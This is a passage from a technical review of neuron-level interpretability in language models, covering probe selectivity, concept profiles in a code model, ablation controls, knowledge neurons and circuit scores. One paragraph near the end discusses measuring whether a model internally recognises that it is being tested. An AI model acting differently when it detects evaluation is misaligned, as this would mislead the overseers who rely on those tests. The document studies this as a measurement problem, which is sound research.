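| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have reached much of its accuracy by memorising. Measuring selectivity instead of accuracy also reversed the ranking of ELMo's two layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

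Other researchers have criticised the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has a single label in the control task, so the task rewards pure memorisation and is unlike language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective method in the study, although another test had suggested the opposite. One possible reason is that the model's representations help with the control task, in which case a high control score reflects the representations as well as the probe.

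The idea is easy to adapt to surface cues other than words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning lead a model to the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state comes. To control for this, the study shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, with AUROC higher by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

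Selectivity measures what a probe could have memorised, but it doesn't show whether a particular neuron responds to nouns or to the word "dog". Testing that requires using the same word in a different grammatical role.

### One token, in and out of its role

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, did this for Python, where a parser can determine the role of every token without human judgement. The model is OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code with 147,456 neurons. For each construct, meaning a piece of Python grammar or the name of a built-in function or class, the method has five steps:

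1. Generate set A, prompts that contain the construct in its role. For the "for" loop, these contain lines such as `for x in range(3):`.
2. Generate set B, prompts that contain the same token outside that role, mostly in a string, a comment or a name. Everything around the token, such as variable names, nesting and nearby statements, should vary in the same way in both sets, at rates taken from 253,398 real Python files.
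3. Generate set C, ordinary code chosen without regard to any construct, and measure each neuron's average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on it. Do this separately for 20 kinds of position, defined by the type of token and how far into the prompt it comes.
4. Read every neuron's activation $x$ at the construct's first token, convert it to $z = (x-\mu)/\sigma$, and subtract the average over B from the average over A:

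$$\pi_j = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{p \in A} z_j(p) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p \in B} z_j(p).$$

5. Repeat the procedure with a second draw of A and B that has the same basic code shapes but new surroundings. The difference between the two results is the measurement noise.

The numbers $\pi_j$ for all neurons form the construct's profile. If a neuron's activation averages 3.0 at "for" in loops and 2.0 at "for" elsewhere, and its ordinary standard deviation at such positions is 0.5, its entry is 2. The difference is measured in standard deviations because a difference of 1.0 would mean little for a neuron whose activation ordinarily varies by 10. A neuron that averages 3.0 in both sets gets an entry of 0, however strongly it responds to the word, so Set B serves the same purpose as a control task for a probe.

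Sets A and B each contain 720 prompts per draw. Wilam built prompts for 188 constructs and kept the 169 for which the tokenizer nearly always produced the same first token in both sets. A construct's carrier set is the 5% of neurons with the largest entries, or 7,373 neurons.

### What the carriers of "for" have in common

Python uses "for" in both loops and comprehensions, which build a collection in a single expression, as in `[2 * x for x in prices]`. The carrier sets for the two uses share only 0.25 to 0.27 of their neurons, depending on the kind of comprehension. Two random sets would share 0.05, while sets from two draws of the same prompts share 0.87. If the carriers followed the keyword, the overlap between the two uses should be close to 0.87. The result for "if" is similar, with an overlap of 0.27 between the statement and the conditional expression.

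The reverse comparison keeps the role the same and changes the token. The tokenizer attaches a preceding space to a word, so an indented "for" and a "for" at the start of a line are separate entries in the vocabulary. Their initial vectors are no more alike than those of two random tokens (cosine similarity 0.056). The carrier sets of loops that begin with these two tokens overlap by 0.49, compared with about 0.84 for two draws for a single token.

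| Sets compared | Overlap | Approximate number of shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Two random sets | 0.05 | 370 |
| "For" in a loop and in a comprehension | 0.25 to 0.27 | 1,850 to 1,950 |
| Loops with indented and unindented "for" | 0.49 | 3,650 |
| Two draws of the loop prompts | 0.87 | 6,450 |

Wilam concludes that the model's "for" is neither a token nor a role. Overlap is far above chance when either the token or the role is shared, but in both cases it is well below the overlap between repeated draws.

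The first half of this conclusion depends partly on the design. Subtracting set B removes pure word detectors before the comparison, so the low overlap shows only that most of the remaining carriers do not respond to "for" as a keyword of any kind. When two constructs share a token, as loops and comprehensions share "for", almost a fifth of their B prompts on average also contain the token in the other construct's role. This lowers the ranking of neurons that respond equally in both roles, so it probably reduces the overlap somewhat. Loops and comprehensions also both go through a collection item by item, so some of the neurons they share may respond to this common meaning rather than to the token.

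The comparison of indented and unindented loops doesn't fully isolate the effect of the token either, because the indented loops in the prompts are inside functions or methods and the unindented ones are not.

*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026), a companion paper, measures how much the carrier sets for the two "for" tokens overlap, as a fraction of the maximum set by repeated draws. The overlap rose from 0.44 after 4.19 billion tokens of training to 0.59 after 2.03 trillion. It rose for all twelve keywords whose token depends on indentation, ending between 0.44 for `match` and 0.71 for `try`. The model therefore brought its representations of the two tokens closer together during training, but never reached a single representation of the role. The paper also tracks which neurons enter and leave the sets over the same period.

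Some of the other overlaps are harder to interpret. Among pairs of a statement and a built-in function, `del` and `delattr` share the largest fraction of their carriers, 0.20, followed by `global` and `globals` with 0.09. Wilam notes that `del` and `delattr` do the same job. But the names in both pairs are also spelled alike, and the tokenizer may well split `delattr` into pieces that begin with "del". When Wilam grouped all the constructs by overlap, exceptions, warnings and comprehensions formed clear groups, but statements did not separate from expressions.

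### Nulls, baselines and failed checks

Wilam ran nine checks on the measurement, including two that the measurement had to pass. In one, Wilam mixed prompts from A and B at random before computing the profile, which should then contain only noise. The real profile was typically 10.7 times as large as the 95th percentile of these shuffled profiles, and at least 7.2 times as large for each of the 31 constructs tested. In the other, Wilam measured the differences between two halves of the same set. The real profile was typically 12.8 times as large as the 95th percentile of those differences.

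As a further baseline, an untrained copy of the model gave responses about a tenth as large as the trained model's. Its carrier sets overlapped by 0.28 between draws, compared with 0.84 for the trained model. The chance level is 0.05, so here too a random network gives partly repeatable results.

Linear probe scores did not reveal the same distinctions. Wilam trained probes to tell A from B, holding out whole code shapes for testing. On the residual stream of the untrained model, their median accuracy was 65%. At every trained checkpoint tested, it was at least 99.8%, and about nine in ten constructs reached 99% or more. The probes separated loops from comprehensions just as easily. One usable difference is enough for a probe to score nearly 100%, so the score can't show whether two roles share a quarter of their neurons or almost none.

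That ease of separation also suggests a problem with the profile. Most B prompts have the token in a string, a comment or a name, so a neuron that only distinguishes running code from quoted text would get a large entry for many constructs. The loop's carriers are indeed most common among neurons that carry many other constructs. Such general neurons may raise all the overlaps a little, but they can't make up most of a carrier set, because unrelated constructs would then overlap much more than they do. A stricter set B for the loop would contain only comprehensions.

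Wilam's own checks show other weaknesses. The shares of nearby constructs in A and B were supposed to differ by no more than 0.15, but the largest difference for each of the eight compound statements, including `for`, was between 0.19 and 0.68. Correcting the imbalance in the `for` prompts moved the profile by 2.95 times the distance between two draws, though the carriers stayed the same within the noise. For `with`, the correction changed the carriers too, and the old and new sets overlapped by only 0.77. The prompts for `if` and `while` could not be corrected; for `while`, this was because every B prompt contained a comparison.

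The profile also depends on the mixture of prompts. Changing the proportions of features such as nesting and length moved it by a median of 2.3 times the distance between draws, and only 4 of 188 constructs moved less than the distance between draws. The overall pattern mostly survived, with a median cosine similarity of 0.91, but a statement that a particular neuron carries `for` is true only for a particular population of prompts. The distance between draws is also too small a measure of noise for some purposes, because both draws use the same eight basic shapes for each construct and so leave out the effect of using other shapes.

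The work is a single-author preprint about one small model, tested on generated code in one programming language. Wilam lists replication on a second model as future work. Removing the carriers harmed the model's predictions more than removing random neurons did, so the carriers contribute to those predictions. However, the exact overlaps need to be replicated elsewhere before anyone builds on them.

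### The same controls in ordinary language

To use the design on English, a researcher would need a list of concepts chosen in advance, a reference corpus, and people or a tagger to identify each word's role. The hardest part is set B, because what counts as a word being out of its role differs from word to word. Several controls can share the work. Suppose a description claims that a neuron responds to low temperature:

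| Control | Example | Expected if the description is right | What this result rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal pair | "The soup was cold" / "The soup was late" | fires only on the first | a response to soup or to the sentence pattern |
| Same word, another sense | "After days of sneezing, she still had a cold" | silent | a response to the spelling alone |
| Word in quotation marks | "He forgot how to spell 'cold'" | weak or silent | a response to the word wherever it occurs |
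| Synonym | "The soup was chilly" | fires | a detector for "cold" alone |
| Translation | "Die Suppe war kalt" | fires | a response limited to English words |
| None of the usual words | "Ice had formed on the soup" | fires by the end | a stored list of words for cold |

Quoting a word works best for testing grammatical roles. A quoted "not" doesn't negate anything, but a quoted "cold" may still evoke temperature, so a weak response to it would be hard to interpret. A next-token model processes each word using only the text before it, so the clue to the word's sense must come first. This rules out sentences like "The cold kept her in bed with a fever".

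*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) applied two of these controls to the MLP neurons of nine self-supervised models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. The study took 407 nouns and verbs with clearly different senses from a corpus in which people had marked the sense of each word. It then compared activations between sentences with the same word in the same sense ($M_{\text{both}}$), the same word in different senses ($M_{\text{word}}$), synonyms ($M_{\text{sense}}$), and unrelated words ($M_{\text{neither}}$). The lexical contribution ratio is

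$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{word}} - M_{\text{sense}}}{M_{\text{both}} - M_{\text{neither}}}.$$

The ratio is positive if sharing a word makes activations more similar than sharing a meaning does, and it was positive in all nine models. For example, the average cosine similarity in LLaMA-2 70B was 0.117 for the same word in different senses and 0.076 for synonyms, which gives a ratio of 0.45. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 to 0.29 with depth.

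This does not necessarily contradict Wilam's result for code, where a shared role went with more overlap than a shared token, because the two studies compare different things. Wilam subtracts the response to the token before comparing, whereas Ait Hou and Hwa compare whole activations, including the word detectors. They also read the neurons at the word itself, which favours the word because next-token models have not yet processed the rest of the sentence. In BERT and ELECTRA, which process the text on both sides of the word, the ratio fell more steeply with depth.

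Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the effect is not simply left over from the embeddings, the model's initial vectors for each token. They required the ratio to be higher in the MLP layers than in the embeddings, where it was between 0.71 and 0.88. GPT-2 fails this criterion in most or all of its layers. A simpler reading is that the word's influence starts high and gradually falls as the influence of its meaning grows.

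The study called a neuron sense-selective if the difference between its average activations for two senses of a word was more than twice its standard deviation. Less than 1% of neurons passed. Some of these may have passed by chance, because the study required only five sentences per sense. If the activations of neurons unrelated to sense were normally distributed, about 1.3% of those neurons would pass with exactly five sentences per sense, but only about 0.03% would with ten.

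Ablation gave mixed support. In GPT-2, replacing the activations of neurons selective for the first sense with their averages raised perplexity by 2.62 on that sense and 0.10 on the second. Doing the same to neurons selective for the second sense raised perplexity by 0.55 on that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on the first. But replacing random neurons lowered perplexity by 0.64 and 0.32 on the two senses, so the 0.55 increase is not clearly larger than noise.

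They also found that between 18% and 36% of the active SAE features they examined responded similarly to different senses of a word, and concluded that such features encode the word's form. That doesn't always follow. Their main example is too general to be detecting the form of any one word, since it responded similarly to both senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "win", and was active on 47.5% of inputs.

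The best result with synonyms comes from a model that processes both speech and text. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) identified neurons for emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni using sentences such as "The speaker feels angry", then repeated the search with "furious" instead of "angry" and similar replacements for four other emotions. The two sets of neurons for the same emotion overlapped with an average IoU of 0.52 to 0.53, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for sets for different emotions. Switching off the sets found with synonyms reduced the accuracy of emotion recognition by 8% to 16%, depending on their size, almost as much as switching off the original sets (9% to 19%). Switching off random sets reduced it by only 2% to 4%. Some of the overlap may come from the recordings, since only the text changed between the two searches.

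A neuron that responds to both "angry" and "furious" might be responding to the similar contexts in which the words occur, rather than to their meaning. Regneri, Abdelhalim and Laue (2024) faced this problem in *Detecting Conceptual Abstraction in LLMs* when they tested whether BERT represents the relation between a thing and its category. They put pairs such as "raven" and "animal" into sentences like "I like ravens and other animals". For comparison, they replaced "animal" with an equally general term, such as "person", or with a word very similar to "raven", such as "crow".

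A linear classifier given only BERT's attention between the two nouns distinguished true pairs from equally general ones with 88% accuracy, and from similar ones with 84%, where guessing would give 50%. So similarity between words does not explain the whole difference. But "I like ravens and other crows" is also an odd sentence, and Regneri and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may partly have separated sensible sentences from absurd ones. The same matched pairs would work for studying neurons instead of attention.

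Translations of a word usually share little of its spelling, so they can help separate a concept from a word. Arora and colleagues found a neuron in an early layer with the automatic description "the word 'kalter' or its variants", in the context of cold conditions or weather. The examples include German "kaltes" and Spanish "fria". The neuron seems to respond to a concept rather than one spelling, but it could also respond to just a short list of foreign words, especially so early in the model. Testing it on English "cold" and on "kalt" in a sentence about a cold person would help distinguish these explanations.

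Interpreting a neuron takes at least two controls. The table below gives invented averages for three neurons, in units of each neuron's ordinary standard deviation. All three would look like detectors of low temperature to someone who saw only their strongest examples.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cold", low temperature | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| "Cold", the illness | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
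| "Chilly", low temperature | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Neuron 1 mostly responds to the word. The word "cold" raises its activation by 2.0 whether or not the sentence is about temperature, and the temperature sense adds only 0.8. Neuron 2 passes the test with another sense and would have a large entry in a profile like Wilam's, but it fails the test with the synonym because it responds to one word in one sense. Only neuron 3 responds to the meaning.

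Even neuron 3 could have learned that "cold" and "chilly" go together. The researcher should therefore keep some synonyms, languages and descriptions that don't name the concept out of the search, and use them only for the final test, on two separate samples of sentences. A neuron that has stored a list of words will fail on words outside that list.

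## Testing whether the model uses a neuron by removing or changing it

A neuron could respond to descriptions of low temperature in every wording and language and still have no effect on the model's predictions. To test whether it has an effect, researchers can ablate it, steer it, or add noise to it, as Wang and colleagues did with skill neurons. The interpretation of the result depends on what replaced the original activation and what else the researchers changed for comparison.

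### What to replace the activation with

Suppose a neuron's activation $h$ is 6 in negated sentences and 4 in plain ones, and a later neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(h-3)$. One sentence in ten is negated, so the average of $h$ is 4.2. The table shows what the later neuron outputs after each kind of replacement.

| Replacement for $h$ | Negated sentence | Plain sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
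| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Average (4.2) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Value from a random sentence | usually 1 | usually 1 |
| Value from a matched sentence of the other kind | 1 | 3 |
| Twice the original value | 9 | 5 |

Zeroing assumes that an activation of zero means whatever the neuron represents is absent. This is reasonable for a ReLU neuron that is silent most of the time, but here it removes a constant signal that later neurons rely on. The model may then do worse on plain sentences too, although the neuron only indicates that they are not negated. The choice of replacement value can also determine the result, as it did for one of Mondal and colleagues' sets of language neurons.

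Replacing the activation with its average keeps the constant signal and removes the differences between inputs. However, the average may be a value that the neuron never takes. If half the sentences were negated, the average would be 5 and the later neuron would always produce 2, a value it never produces in the intact model.

Resampled ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen input, and repeats this for many inputs. The neuron does take each of these values, but they may conflict with the rest of the model's state. If a second neuron also marks negation, a value copied from an input without negation gives the model one signal for negation and one against it, a combination that may never have occurred in training.

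Copying the neuron's activation from a matched prompt gives a more precise test. "The lamp is not on, so the room is" and "The lamp is now on, so the room is" differ in one word. If the neuron represents negation, copying its activation from the "now" prompt into the "not" prompt should move the answer from "dark" towards "bright", and the opposite swap should do the reverse. The test assumes that the prompts differ only in the concept, but the words always differ too. A neuron that detects only the word "not" could therefore pass. In the swaps by Huang and colleagues, the neurons that followed particular words did best. The researcher should therefore repeat the test with "never".

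Steering tests whether a stronger activation has a stronger effect, as it should. It is also the easiest way to push a model outside its normal states. In the example, doubling makes the later neuron produce 9, three times its usual maximum. As with entropy neurons, a very large activation can also change the output through the normalisation step, which has nothing to do with negation. It is safer to try several strengths within the neuron's range on ordinary text, because an effect that appears only at ten times the normal activation is weak evidence of what the neuron normally does.

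### What to compare the result with

Removing any part of a model may do some harm, so the usual control is to ablate random sets with the same number of neurons. But ablating the selected neurons could do more harm just because it moves the residual stream further. Replacing an activation $h$ with $h'$ moves the stream by a distance of $|h-h'|\,\lVert w_{\text{out}}\rVert$. If the selected neurons have activations around 5 and random ones around 0.1, zeroing a selected neuron moves the stream about fifty times as far when their output weights are equally long. A fairer control uses many sets of neurons from the same layers that move the stream by similar distances. If ablating the selected set does more harm than ablating each of 99 matched sets, the probability of that happening by luck is 1%.

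Researchers also need to test the model on an unrelated task, to rule out neurons that it needs for everything. The model must score well above chance on this task before the neuron is removed or changed. If it scores only 27% on questions with four choices, where guessing would score 25%, its accuracy can hardly fall, so a small drop would be poor evidence that the neuron is specific to the original task.

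Researchers should write down which answers they expect to become more or less likely before they intervene. An ablation changes the probability of every token in the vocabulary, often tens of thousands of them, so someone who looks through the changes afterwards will probably find a few that fit the neuron's description even if the description is wrong.

### Language units in ten models

Neuroscientists locate the language areas of a person's brain by comparing its activity during sentences and during strings of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) adapted this method in *The LLM Language Network*. They gave language models 240 sentences and 240 such strings, and ranked units by the difference in average activation between the two sets, relative to how much the activations varied. The units are entries of the residual stream after each transformer block, so they lack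 the privileged basis that neurons have. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 1% contains 1,310 of 131,072 units.

The study covers 18 models, and the language ablations used ten of them. The benchmarks were SyntaxGym (grammar), BLiMP (choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair) and GLUE (a broader set of language tasks). The table gives average scores in percent, calculated from the results for each of the ten models.

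| Benchmark | Intact | Top 0.125% of language units removed | Random 0.125% removed | Top 1% of language units removed | Random 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyntaxGym | 80.8 | 62.8 | 80.4 | 34.4 | 78.0 |
| BLiMP | 82.7 | 71.7 | 82.5 | 58.7 | 80.8 |
| GLUE | 56.5 | 48.5 | 56.2 | 41.3 | 54.0 |

Without their top 1% of language units, four of the models scored between 49% and 54% on BLiMP, where guessing gives 50%. The smallest ablation lowered the average score over the three benchmarks by 24 points in Gemma 2B but by less than 2 in Llama 3.1 8B.

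The researchers chose the units on separate material and without looking at the benchmark scores, so the large drops aren't an artefact of the selection. The models clearly depend on these units, but it is less clear that the units are specialised for language. The units cluster in certain layers, whereas the researchers drew three random sets for comparison from the whole of each model, without matching them for layer or activity. The researchers also don't report which value replaced the ablated activations.

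After losing the 1% of its units identified as language units, Llama 3.1 8B continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O of An O of". It still gave the familiar ending when random units were removed instead. Removing units that the model needs for every input could cause the same collapse. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't do any task given in words. Continuing a series of numbers or a piece of code would be a better unrelated task for comparison. The language units responded less to equations and code than to sentences, but AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the damaged models only on language benchmarks.

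The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning and social understanding. To find reasoning units, the study compared hard sums such as 151 + 192 with easy ones such as 7 + 15. To find social units, it compared ten stories about people with false beliefs to ten about outdated photographs, maps or other records. It then removed the top 1% of units from ten models trained to follow instructions, and reported specialised reasoning units in three models and social units in four.

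On multiple-choice mathematics, the ten models averaged 37.5% when intact, 34.3% with their reasoning units removed and 35.7% with random units removed. The results for Qwen2.5 3B show why the random control matters. Removing the model's reasoning units lowered its score from 48.8% to 39.8%, but removing random units lowered it about as much, to 39.4%.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also predicted that removing reasoning units would do more harm on harder questions. This prediction failed for Phi-3.5, although they count it among the three models that show the pattern. Its score fell by 14.0 points on the easiest questions and by only 4.6 on the hardest. The score on the hardest questions did have less room to fall, since the intact model got 32% of them right and guessing gives 25%.

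On questions about false beliefs, removing social units lowered accuracy by 14 to 16 points in four models, compared with 4 to 10 for random units. In Phi-3.5, removing either set reduced accuracy from 51% to 18%. In Qwen2.5 3B, removing random units reduced it from 82% to 47%, while removing social units reduced it only to 77%. Such models may still have social units. The search ranked more than 70,000 units in Qwen2.5 3B using 20 stories, so many of the top units may have ranked highly by chance.

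### Why a neuron can matter even when removing it does nothing

Suppose a neuron adds 3 to the logit of "dark", and a later neuron adds $\text{ReLU}(3-x)$, where $x$ is the logit so far. In the intact model, $x$ is 3, so the later neuron adds 0 and the total is 3. When researchers ablate the first neuron, $x$ is 0 and the later neuron adds 3, so the total is still 3. The ablation has no effect on the logit, even though the first neuron produced all of it in the intact model.

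Researchers can detect this compensation by keeping the later neurons at their original activations during the ablation. The logit then falls to 0. Stolfo and colleagues similarly held the normalisation's divisor fixed. One of their results also suggests how compensation can arise in a real model. Disabling the induction heads, which make GPT-2 small confident in repeated text, also weakened neuron 2378, which works against them, and this should have offset some of the lost confidence.

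Even if later layers don't react to a neuron's removal, a spare copy can hide the neuron's role. Chen, Cao and Chen (2024) report that different neurons can store the same fact, so removing one may leave the fact available through another. Ablating both would reveal this, but testing every pair among 1,000 candidate neurons would take 499,500 ablations.

Measuring probability or accuracy can also hide an ablation's effect. Suppose the logit of "dark" is 8 higher than that of "bright" and the ablation removes 3 of this lead. Considering only these two words, the probability of "dark" falls only from 0.9997 to 0.993. The model still gives the right answer, so its accuracy is unchanged. Comparing logits would show that the neuron supplied more than a third of the lead.

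### The dispute over knowledge neurons

The best-known attempt to tie facts to single neurons is by Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They gave BERT sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ..." and scored each MLP neuron by integrated gradients. Let $\bar w$ be the neuron's actual activation and $P(v)$ the probability of the correct answer when the researchers set the activation to $v$. The score is

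$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar w\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha,$$

which they approximated with 20 steps. The integral adds up the changes in $P$ as the activation rises from zero to its actual value, so the exact score equals $P(\bar w)-P(0)$, the loss of probability from zeroing that neuron alone. In the earlier example, where an activation of 4 is the correct answer's logit and the other answer's logit is 0, the score is $0.982-0.5=0.482$, so it does not underrate the neuron as the simpler gradient score did.

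To exclude neurons that depended on the wording, Dai and colleagues phrased each fact in several ways, almost nine on average. For each phrasing, they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons that most phrasings had in common, adjusting the required proportion of phrasings until two to five neurons remained on average. This left about four neurons per fact. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, and facts about different relations shared almost none.

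Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When the researchers instead chose neurons by their high activations, zeroing lowered the probability by 1.5% and doubling lowered it by 1.3%. So a neuron can be highly active without being important for a fact. However, the zeroing result is close to circular, because the score selects neurons whose removal lowers the probability. Doubling is a more independent test, because the score only covers activations up to the actual value.

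New sentences from the web also provide evidence. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on sentences that contained both parts of a fact, compared with 0.019 on sentences that contained only the subject. But the neurons may be responding to particular words rather than to the fact. The neurons for Ireland's capital responded strongly to "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland", and much less to a sentence that called Dublin an iconic destination but didn't contain the word "capital".

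Dai and colleagues then tried to change facts. They subtracted the old answer's word vector from the neurons' output weights and added eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, but in none when they edited random neurons. However, this edit makes a neuron promote the new answer whenever it is active, and random neurons are probably almost inactive on the prompt. Equally active neurons would have been a fairer control. Their experiment on erasing relations has a better control. Removing the outputs of 20 neurons linked to places of birth roughly doubled perplexity on that relation and raised it by 1.1% on the others.

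*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same scoring method to grammar. In BERT, the method found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". The plural neuron appeared in the results for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun. Zeroing it made plural words less likely and most singular ones more likely, including words not used in the search, such as "several" and "every".

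They conclude that the method does not pick out knowledge in particular, since grammar and facts can be localised equally well, and to the same upper layers. They also conclude that the plural neuron responds to which words tend to occur together instead of the rule, since zeroing it also made "scattered" less likely, although "scattered rioting" is correct English.

Both conclusions are less damaging than they may sound. A model could have neurons for grammar as well as for facts, and Dai and colleagues say that their method could apply to other kinds of knowledge. The result for "scattered" is also expected if the neuron represents plurality. "Scattered" is more common before plural nouns, so a good model should give the word a higher probability when a plural noun is likely to follow.

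The stronger objection is that the edits had weak effects. Zeroing the neurons overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices between two forms, such as "that" and "those". Niu and colleagues also cite an evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons succeeded in changing a fact in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and the data. The neurons may still take part in the prediction, since other parts of the model could compensate for the edit or hold copies of the same information. But if the rest of the model usually gives the right answer without these neurons, it is misleading to say that they store the fact.

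Niu and colleagues tested ROME, a method that edits an MLP layer's weights instead of the activations of single neurons. After they used it to change "dentist" to "lawyer" in a sentence about treating a toothache, GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for "tooth pain". The edit therefore failed the synonym control described in the previous section. In another example, they made the model name Rome as the capital of Canada, but it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". This result is weaker evidence, because Rome would still be the capital of Italy after such a change. The tests show that the edit was tied to particular words. Since ROME changes a whole layer, they are weaker evidence about the neurons that Dai and colleagues found.

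Later work has supported both sides. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, extended the method to Llama 2 7B by turning longer answers into multiple-choice questions. They lowered the scores of neurons that recurred across many questions and excluded those that promoted common words or option letters. This left about 13 neurons per question on school subjects and 15 per question on facts in six languages. Setting these neurons to zero changed whether the answer was right for 18.2% of the school-subject questions and 24.8% of the factual ones, compared with 0.3% for random sets of the same size.

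They also measured how much the neurons affected unrelated questions. Zeroing changed the probability of the correct answer 5.6 times as much for related questions as for unrelated ones in the school subjects, and 36 times as much in the language data. For highly active neurons, the ratio was about 1 in both. But the unrelated questions came from another field, so this test can't distinguish a neuron for a single fact from one for Arabic or for biology in general. The school subjects shared between 35% and 49% of their neurons.

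By contrast, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Localization* that assigning each fact to a few neurons is too rigid and neglects attention. These positions are compatible, because a few neurons can have a measurable effect on an answer that also depends on attention and many other neurons.

### Finding out which concept the model uses

An intervention can show that the model uses a neuron without showing what the neuron represents. The plural neuron in BERT might represent grammatical number, respond to nouns that end in "s", or respond to specific words that often occur with "these". In all three cases, zeroing the neuron should make "these" less likely before "horses".

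To choose between them, researchers have to intervene on inputs for which the accounts predict different effects. "Children" is plural but has no final "s", so an effect there would count against the second account. The word "sheep" allows a stricter test. BERT uses the text on both sides of a hidden word, so researchers can hide the word before "sheep are" and the word before "sheep is". Only the verb then shows whether the noun is plural. If zeroing the neuron weakens BERT's prediction of "these" before "sheep are" but has little effect on its prediction of "this" before "sheep is", the result favours the number account over the other two.

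*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues for testing descriptions by intervention rather than by a less demanding method. A natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, has two modified copies of a language model. One turns an activation vector $h$ from a single layer into a short English description, and the other turns the description back into a vector $\hat h$. Training reduces $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$, so a description counts as good if the second copy can recover the activation from it. In three Claude models, the recovered vectors captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

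Šekrst and Geld argue that this test checks whether a description identifies the activation, but not whether it correctly explains what the activation does. Suppose a description reads "active on 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'; the model is deciding to soften bad news". If the first half is enough to reconstruct the activation vector, the second half could be false without lowering the score, as long as its wording doesn't make the reconstruction less accurate. An intervention could refute the second half, because if it is true, the model should become blunter when the activation is removed.

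The argument is conceptual and comes with no new experiments, but results from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues support it. They removed single claims about the input text from the descriptions, and the reconstruction error increased more when the claim was true than when it was false. Removing a false claim close to the subject increased the error more than removing an unrelated false one, so a false claim can help the reconstruction if it is near enough to the truth. Both trends were noisy. The rate of invented details stayed flat during training. The experiment covered only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was doing.

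The criticism also applies to scores that measure only how well a description predicts when a neuron fires. However, Šekrst and Geld are too optimistic when they write that an intervention would distinguish a true explanation from a false one "at once", because it can do so only if the two explanations predict different outputs.

In one case study by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a description indicated that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed the word to "mouse", reconstructed a vector from each version, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. But the difference vector may only promote the word "mouse", much as Dai and colleagues wrote new answers directly into a neuron's output weights. If so, the steering would work even if the model had never planned to write "rabbit". Removing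 the supposed plan without adding another word would test the description more directly.

The same problem arises when researchers describe a model as believing that someone is testing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their measure of this state changed as expected when they steered models towards and away from it and when they made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state tracking how artificial a prompt looks would produce the same results. To tell these two states apart, researchers would need tests that look like ordinary requests and ordinary requests that look like tests, along with some independent sign that the model has recognised which is which.

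## Tracing how neurons combine to solve a task

Ablating a neuron can show that an answer depends on it, but not how the neuron works with the rest of the model to produce that answer. To find out, researchers trace a circuit, a small set of units and connections that they claim produces a behaviour. Most recent studies trace circuits through SAE features or similar learned units, because researchers expect neurons to be too hard to read. Arora and colleagues traced circuits through neurons and found that a neuron circuit for verb agreement could be about as small as one made of SAE features.

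### Two scores for a circuit

Take the sentence "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" and not "has". Let $m$ be the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over test sentences. In the intact model $M$ this lead is $m(M)$. To test a circuit $C$, Arora and colleagues replace every neuron outside it with its average and measure the lead $m(C)$ that remains. They then do the opposite, replacing only the neurons in the circuit, to get $m(\overline{C})$. Replacing all the neurons gives the baseline $m(\varnothing)$. The two scores are

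$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

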